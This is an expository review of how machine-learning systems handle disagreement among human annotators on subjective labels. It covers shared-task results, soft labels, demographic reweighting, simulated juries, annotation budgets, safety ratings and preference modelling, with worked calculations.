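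One task was to predict each item's label distribution and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The organisers replaced the cross-entropy of earlier editions with simpler distances, using the Manhattan distance for irony and the Wasserstein distance for sarcasm. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and real share of each label. If 60% of people find a reply ironic and the model predicts 50%, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

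For individuals, the irony score is the share of wrong labels, and the sarcasm score is the average error as a share of the scale's range. Lower is better for every score in this table. The last row is a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data.

| System | Sarcasm, distribution | Sarcasm, individuals | Irony, distribution | Irony, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
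| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.156 | 0.422 | 0.289 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.172 | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.228 | 0.447 | 0.319 |
| PromotionGo | – | – | 0.428 | – |
| Most frequent | 1.170 | 0.239 | 0.518 | 0.316 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tasks, is a large language model trained on more than 40 datasets in which annotators disagree, and then on the competition's data. For each prediction, its prompt included as many of the annotator's own labelled examples as would fit. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made a negligible difference. DeMeVa also prompts a language model with each annotator's examples, and twinhter is based on BERT.

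On irony, most systems beat the baseline at predicting distributions, but only Opt-ICL was significantly better at predicting individuals. It got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for giving everyone the same label. PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place on the irony distributions without using information about annotators. On sarcasm, twinhter's distributions were 29% closer to the real ones than the baseline's, but its individual predictions were not significantly better. Reporting only the distribution score could easily have made a system seem better at predicting individual annotators than it was.

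Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that individual irony labels were hard to predict because there were so many annotators. This can't be the whole explanation, because several systems clearly beat the baseline on the sarcasm data, which have more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186). Perhaps the six-point sarcasm scale gives a model more information about people's rating habits than the yes-or-no irony question does.

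The improvements were much larger on the two datasets with four annotators. On paraphrases, twinhter's average error was 8% of the scale's range, compared with 36% for the baseline. The three leading systems also used these annotators' written explanations for their labels, which a website's users would rarely supply.

The three leading systems all derived their distributions from their predictions for individual annotators, an approach that the relationship between the two errors supports. But every test annotator was also in the training data, so the organisers acknowledge that the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

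### What else should a good model do?

Researchers could score individuals and distributions correctly and still miss much of what matters to users. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, propose seven requirements for a model that deals with subjective questions:

1. Recognise when a question is subjective.
2. Recognise what kind of subjectivity is involved.
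3. Recognise why it arises.
4. Predict people's judgements accurately.
5. Match how common each opinion is.
6. Represent all perspectives, including those of minorities.
7. Express them in a way that helps the user.

The second requirement is based on a distinction between ambiguity and what Khurana and colleagues call polyphony. A comment is ambiguous if it lacks information that readers need. For example, whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it. A comment is polyphonic if people understand it equally well but judge it differently. "I hate boomers" has a clear meaning, but people disagree over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. A clarifying question is the appropriate response to an ambiguous comment, but it would not settle disagreement over a polyphonic one. A model could predict everyone's labels correctly for both kinds of comment without identifying which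 ones need clarification.

The requirements can also conflict. An answer that lists every perspective satisfies the sixth but may overwhelm the reader and so fail the seventh.

Khurana and colleagues checked 64 papers against the list. Most tested whether a model predicts judgements accurately, very few tested whether it recognises the kind of subjectivity or the reason for it, and none tested how well it expresses different views to a user. They describe these counts as indicative because their search wasn't exhaustive and only one person classified each paper. None of the seven requirements includes a test on new annotators, so a model could do well on all of them for a fixed panel of people and still fail for everyone else.

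### How predictable is anyone?

A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without an estimate of the highest accuracy possible. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared classifiers with human annotators in 13 languages, treated agreement between annotators as the approximate upper limit. That limit suits a model that predicts the same label for every annotator. A model that uses the annotator's identity can exceed it, and its own limit depends on how consistently each annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again.

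Researchers rarely measure whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive reported this. They also had 16 people in the United States label 50 items for each of four tasks, then relabel them two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed strongly about all of these items.

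| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The 74.4% for offensiveness is not itself the limit on a model's accuracy, because a person's earlier label is also partly random. Suppose Ema gives her usual answer to each item with probability *q*. Her two labels match if both are her usual answer or neither is:

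$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.744 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.85$$

Suppose an annotator labels the same comments twice and her labels match 74.4% of the time. If she is equally consistent on every comment, a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 85% of the time. If she is perfectly consistent on about half the comments and chooses at random on the rest, no model could predict more than 74.4% of her labels. The limit for these comments is therefore somewhere between 74% and 85%.

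The same calculation with the agreement between two people, 68.3%, gives a limit of 68% to 80% for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. If the same extreme holds in both calculations, perfect knowledge of each person would add only about 5 or 6 points, even on comments chosen because people disagree about them. This is a rough estimate from a small experiment, but it suggests that some of the gains in this research are small because little improvement was possible.

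The limit also depends on the time between the two rounds, because people become less consistent as it grows, and on how the researcher counts a match. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator who relabelled 232 images after three months changed 54% of the labels. But for 94% of the 161 images rated for visibility both times, the two ratings were within one step of each other. This person would look almost unpredictable if the score counted only exact matches, but not if it measured the average distance between ratings.

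*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes another approach, in which Gordon and colleagues estimate each annotator's stable opinion and score a classifier against it. This removes some of the randomness from the labels but keeps the differences between people. Classifiers scored far lower this way than on standard measures, so their errors were not mostly due to people contradicting themselves.

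Repeated labels would also help explain why dissenters are so hard to predict. If a model predicts 60% of Ema's labels correctly, and she gives the same label again only 62% of the time, a better model could gain little. But if she gives the same label 90% of the time, she has stable opinions that the model hasn't learned. The 16 people in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues were about equally consistent, with rates from 67.5% to 81.5%. This suggests that inconsistency doesn't explain large differences in accuracy, but the evidence is weak because 14 of the 30 people who started didn't finish, and the least careful may have been among them.

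## What should a model be trained on when annotators disagree?

The best training data depend on what the predictions are for. Models predict the judgements of new individuals badly, which is a serious problem for a product that is supposed to tailor its judgements to each user, but hardly matters for the many uses that only require an estimate of what a population or group would think.

| Training data | Suitable purpose | Assumption about people outside the data | Does failure on new annotators matter? |
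|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | Applying a written rule | They would accept the rule's answer | No |
| Label distribution | Estimating how divided people are | They are divided in the same way as the annotators | Not if the annotators are a fair sample |
| Reweighted labels | Estimating a particular population's views | They label like the annotators in their group | Only if group averages don't carry over |
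| Individual labels | Predicting particular people | They will supply some labels of their own | Yes, if the users are new |
| Panel of simulated annotators | Giving chosen people or groups a say | The panel can stand in for them | Not for the panel, but it does for anyone outside it |

### One label or a distribution

A single label suits tasks that need one standard, but on subjective items it trains a model to make confident predictions about comments that divide people. The simplest alternative is a soft label, a label distribution used as the training target. For the comment about voting, the target is 0.6 for a rating of 1 and 0.2 each for a 4 and a 5. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these shares and the model's predicted probabilities.

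A developer can get almost the same result from individual labels without annotator IDs. Suppose that each time training reaches an item, it draws one person's label *y* at random. If *p* is the label distribution and *q* is the model's prediction, the expected loss is

$$E_{y \sim p}[-\log q_y] = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The right-hand side is the soft-label loss. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives this proof and compares the two methods on photographs each labelled by about 50 people. Both methods had a loss of 0.51 on new photographs, while training on majority votes gave 0.73. Individual labels therefore add little to a soft label unless the model also receives information about who gave them.

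Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found that training on soft labels did not reduce accuracy. On POPQUORN's politeness ratings, models trained on soft labels and on majority votes both predicted the most common rating 52% of the time. But soft labels reduced the KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value any prediction could reach, from 0.43 to 0.36. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32% across three datasets, but their detailed results give an average of about 20%, with 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

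A distribution can generalise to labels from other people even when individual predictions don't. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used pairs of sentences with 100 labels each. Soft labels kept their advantage when the training distributions came from 80 of each pair's labels and the test distributions from the other 20. Both sets came from the same pool of annotators, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for people unlike them.

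Kohli also measured how many labels per item a soft label needs. Ten labels gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the full distribution, but a model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people most. Adding the same amount of doubt to every majority label needs no extra labels, but it can't supply this information. With that method, the correlation between predicted and real disagreement never exceeded 0.49, compared with 0.64 for soft labels.

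### Matching the labels to a population

Annotators are seldom a fair sample of the people a system will serve. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow a correction from opinion polling. PAIR gives each annotator in group *s* the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where *P* is the group's share of the population and *S* is its share of the annotators. PAIR then multiplies the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each label that many times.

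Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are under 50, Dev and Ema are older, and half the population is 50 or over. The weights are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for the younger group and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for the older one. Multiplying both by 2.4 gives 2 and 3, so each younger annotator's rating appears twice and each older annotator's appears three times. The distribution changes from 60/20/20 to 50/25/25, and the mean rises from 2.4 to 2.75.

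Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on simulated annotators. They used real labels for 3,000 tweets to simulate a population split equally between two types of people, one more likely to find a tweet offensive. When the stricter type was under-represented among the annotators, the model's probabilities moved away from the population's views. PAIR brought them back close to what a representative pool would have produced. The F1 score barely changed, because it depends only on yes-or-no predictions. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, PAIR helped only on tweets that people disagreed about.

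Copying labels adds no information. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted people who would produce an estimate of the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 5 of 100 annotators are over 65 but 20% of the population is, weighting the sample to match the population gives each of the five a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of 0.84. The effective sample size then falls from 100 to about 68, and a fifth of the result depends on the opinions of five people.

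The simulation also favoured PAIR, because the two types were the only source of systematic differences between annotators. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics it uses are related to the labels. Age, gender, race and education explain a few percent of real disagreement. Weighting by them can't correct for annotators who are harder to offend than other people with the same demographic profile.

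### Correcting a language model with human labels

A research team that wants a group's average view may not need to train a model at all. It can have a language model label every text and use a smaller number of human labels to measure the model's mistakes. If people from the group rate *n* texts chosen at random from *N*, the estimate of their average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (y_i - \hat y_i)$$

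Here ŷ is the language model's rating and *y* is the person's. If the model's ratings average 2.3 and people rate the sampled texts 0.4 lower than the model does, the estimate is 1.9. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but a better model makes it more precise because the differences between its ratings and people's vary less.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, apply this method to each demographic group separately. They also collect a larger share of the human labels from the groups that the model seems to predict worst, and weight those labels to compensate. The table shows their results for GPT-5.2 on 1,000 POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, averaged over three age groups and 20 trials. The corrected estimates used 200 of the human ratings.

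| Method | 90% target met? Intervals containing the group's average | Average error (points) | Error for ages 50+ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, text only | 12% | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Language model with labelled examples | 53% | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Language model told the group | 13% | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Corrected, random sampling | 95% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, targeted sampling | 95% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

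The human labels account for nearly all the improvement. Targeted sampling helped slightly with the oldest group but made the average over all three groups worse.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested these intervals by comparing each estimate with the average of all the labels in their data. The intervals therefore allow for having only 200 of the 1,000 ratings, but the test can't show whether they cover the views of older Americans who never took part.

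*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model's labels in regression: taking its single most likely label, or using its probabilities, which preserve its uncertainty. The probabilities gave more accurate regression estimates in all nine combinations of model and dataset after correction with human labels, but in only five without correction.

### When to train on individual labels

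Individual labels with annotator IDs are the right training data when the model will serve the people who provided the labels, such as a fixed team of moderators. They also suit a product whose new users will each label some examples. They can be competitive even for predicting label distributions, as Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* when they combined predictions for individual annotators.

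Collecting individual labels makes sense more often than training on them, because a developer can calculate majority votes, distributions and population weights from individual labels and annotators' attributes, but can't recover the individual labels from those results.

### A jury of simulated annotators

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer choose whose opinions decide each case. Their system works as follows:

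1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying attributes such as "Black woman" or "conservative".
2. For each seat, the system randomly picks a matching annotator from the training data.
3. A model predicts how each of these annotators would rate the new comment. It combines a vector for the text with vectors for the annotator and the annotator's groups.
4. The system averages the twelve predicted ratings.
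5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with 100 different juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is at least 1, and the model predicts that women would rate a comment 1.5 on average and men 0.8. A jury of three women and nine men averages 0.975, so the comment does not count as toxic. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.03, which reverses the verdict.

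Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on the toxicity data that Fleisig and colleagues later used. On new comments from known annotators, its average error was 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on merged labels. The standard classifier's error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The jury model's error was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators.

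They also tested whole juries on comments that ten people had rated. The jury model's error in predicting the ten people's average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, so knowing who is on a small panel helps to predict its average rating.

Eighteen moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries that Gordon and colleagues could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as a jury with the same mix of people as the training data. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. The two systems also differ in ways other than jury membership, so a comparison with a jury that matched the training data's mix would show how many decisions changed because of the moderators' choices.

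### What does a simulated juror represent?

Each juror is a model of one real annotator, based largely on about 20 of that person's ratings. The system never has to predict a new person's judgements, so it avoids the failure described in earlier sections. But someone like Ema is not on the jury. Her views count only if the annotators who share her attributes judge comments as she does, and people with the same attributes often disagree.

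A jury can still represent the average view of a group if the group's annotators are a fair sample of it. Drawing 100 juries doesn't test whether they are. If 85 of the juries call a comment toxic, the verdict depends little on which of the available annotators the system drew, but all 100 juries could be wrong about the group if those annotators are unusual.

For example, the test data contain 54 Hispanic conservative men. If the standard deviation of strictness among such men is 0.5, the average for these 54 has a standard error of at least 0.5/√54, or about 0.07, and drawing more juries can't reduce that minimum. For a group of five annotators, it would be about 0.22.

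A developer could add Ema to the jury using only her attributes, but without annotator IDs the model's error is 0.81 even for known annotators, and it might be higher for a new one. Asking Ema to label some comments first would be better.

### How to spend 10,000 labels

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels has to choose between asking a few people many questions and asking many people a few. Suppose that annotators' strictness has a variance of 0.25, that label noise has a variance of 1, and that the developer wants to compare two groups of equal size. With *N* people giving *m* labels each, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

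$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{N}\left(0.25 + \frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

The last column shows the typical error when one person's strictness is inferred with the shrinkage estimate from the section on adaptation. With no labels from that person, the error would be 0.5.

| People | Labels from each | Standard error of group difference | Error in one person's strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
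| 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

If the true difference between the groups is 0.1, the first design gets its direction wrong about 16% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. The second design is therefore much better for reweighting labels, comparing groups or training a model to predict new people's judgements from their attributes. The first is better for modelling those particular 100 people.

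*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models of chatbot preferences. With a fixed number of annotators, some error remains even if each supplies unlimited examples, and only more annotators can reduce it.

Recruiting people also costs money. If screening one person and collecting their attributes costs as much as *c* labels, the number of people is 10,000/(*c* + *m*). Minimising the standard error then means minimising (*c* + *m*)(0.25 + 1/*m*), which gives

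$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{0.25}} = 2\sqrt{c}$$

If recruiting a person costs as much as 25 labels, the best number of labels per person is 10. The developer could then afford 286 people instead of 1,000, and the standard error would be 0.07. Collecting one label from each person would be the cheapest way to compare groups only if recruitment cost almost nothing.

### Safety ratings

Developers use safety ratings to test chatbots as well as to train them. A test set needs ratings from enough people for its result to hold with different annotators. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to test when a difference between two models is statistically significant. Even with 1,000 items, a comparison of average errors needed at least 25 ratings per item.

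The best number of annotators per item can rise when the analysis accounts for the same person rating many items. For DICES, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that it rose from 40 to 100 per conversation. As in the budget problem, this is because one person's ratings aren't independent evidence.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the treatment of annotator disagreement affects the trained chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. About three people rated each response. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combined in different ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses.

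| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, so most of the benefit didn't require keeping the disagreement. The amount of data may explain some of the other differences. Annotators fully agreed on only about 260 of the 1,761 responses (roughly 15%), and many of the others have no majority, since three people can easily choose three different ratings.

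The choice of raters also mattered, though less. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. This shows that group differences too small to predict an individual's ratings can still affect a system trained on thousands of them. The models received no information about the user, so the experiment doesn't support predicting each person's judgement. A lower toxicity score also doesn't prove that the people who disagreed would be happier with the result.

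### Preference comparisons

When people compare two responses, a soft label can preserve their disagreement in the reward model without preserving it in the chatbot. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A reward model that predicts this split correctly gives A a score that is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. Developers then typically train the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. If it was originally equally likely to give either response, the best solution makes the odds of A

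$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. The minority's preference has almost disappeared from the chatbot's behaviour, although the reward model represented it perfectly.

The developer therefore has to decide both how to record a disagreement and what the chatbot should do about it. The chatbot could favour the majority, look for a response that both groups accept, or learn a personalised reward from each user's own comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related question of what the merged preferences measure when several responses to a prompt are acceptable.

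Soft labels are easier to justify for an automatic judge, which only has to predict what people would think. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains such judges to predict the full distribution of human preferences. A developer can then see that a response would divide people before deciding what to do with it.

All of these methods assume that people have preferences to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some comparisons reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on the context, and some reflect no preference. If annotators pick between two similar responses at random, a soft label makes their choices look like a difference of opinion. Asking some people the same question twice would help to distinguish random choices from real disagreement.

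### Stereotypes, privacy and whose views count

Predicting a person's judgement from their attributes risks stereotyping them. Xu and Jurgens warn that models that pool people by demographic group can exaggerate the boundaries between groups and flatten the differences within them. The risk is greatest for small groups, where a model has little data and may rely on stereotypes. Mehrotra and colleagues' targeted sampling also requires more labels from the groups whose judgements language models predict least accurately. These groups are often marginalised already, so the researchers want developers to tell the annotators about the extra work and pay them for it.

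Detailed data about annotators can also expose them. A unique profile that lets a model memorise an annotator could also help someone identify that person and read all their judgements of racist or sexual material. Gordon and colleagues mention that sexual orientation may matter when choosing a jury but is highly private. Removing such attributes doesn't fully solve the problem, because publishing population weights can also raise confidentiality concerns, as Eckman and colleagues note.

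A developer who only needs soft labels can publish distributions and keep the individual records private, but outsiders then can't check whose opinions the labels reflect. For data with sensitive attributes, giving researchers controlled access to the records would be a reasonable compromise.

People have to decide whose views ought to count, whichever method they use to merge or weight labels. Weighting by census figures gives every adult in a country equal influence, including people who dislike the group that a comment attacks. A simulated jury can give that group more influence, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could just as easily fill it with racists. They propose that companies publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They also worry that a company could blame unpopular decisions on its jury, and argue that the company should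 remain accountable for them.
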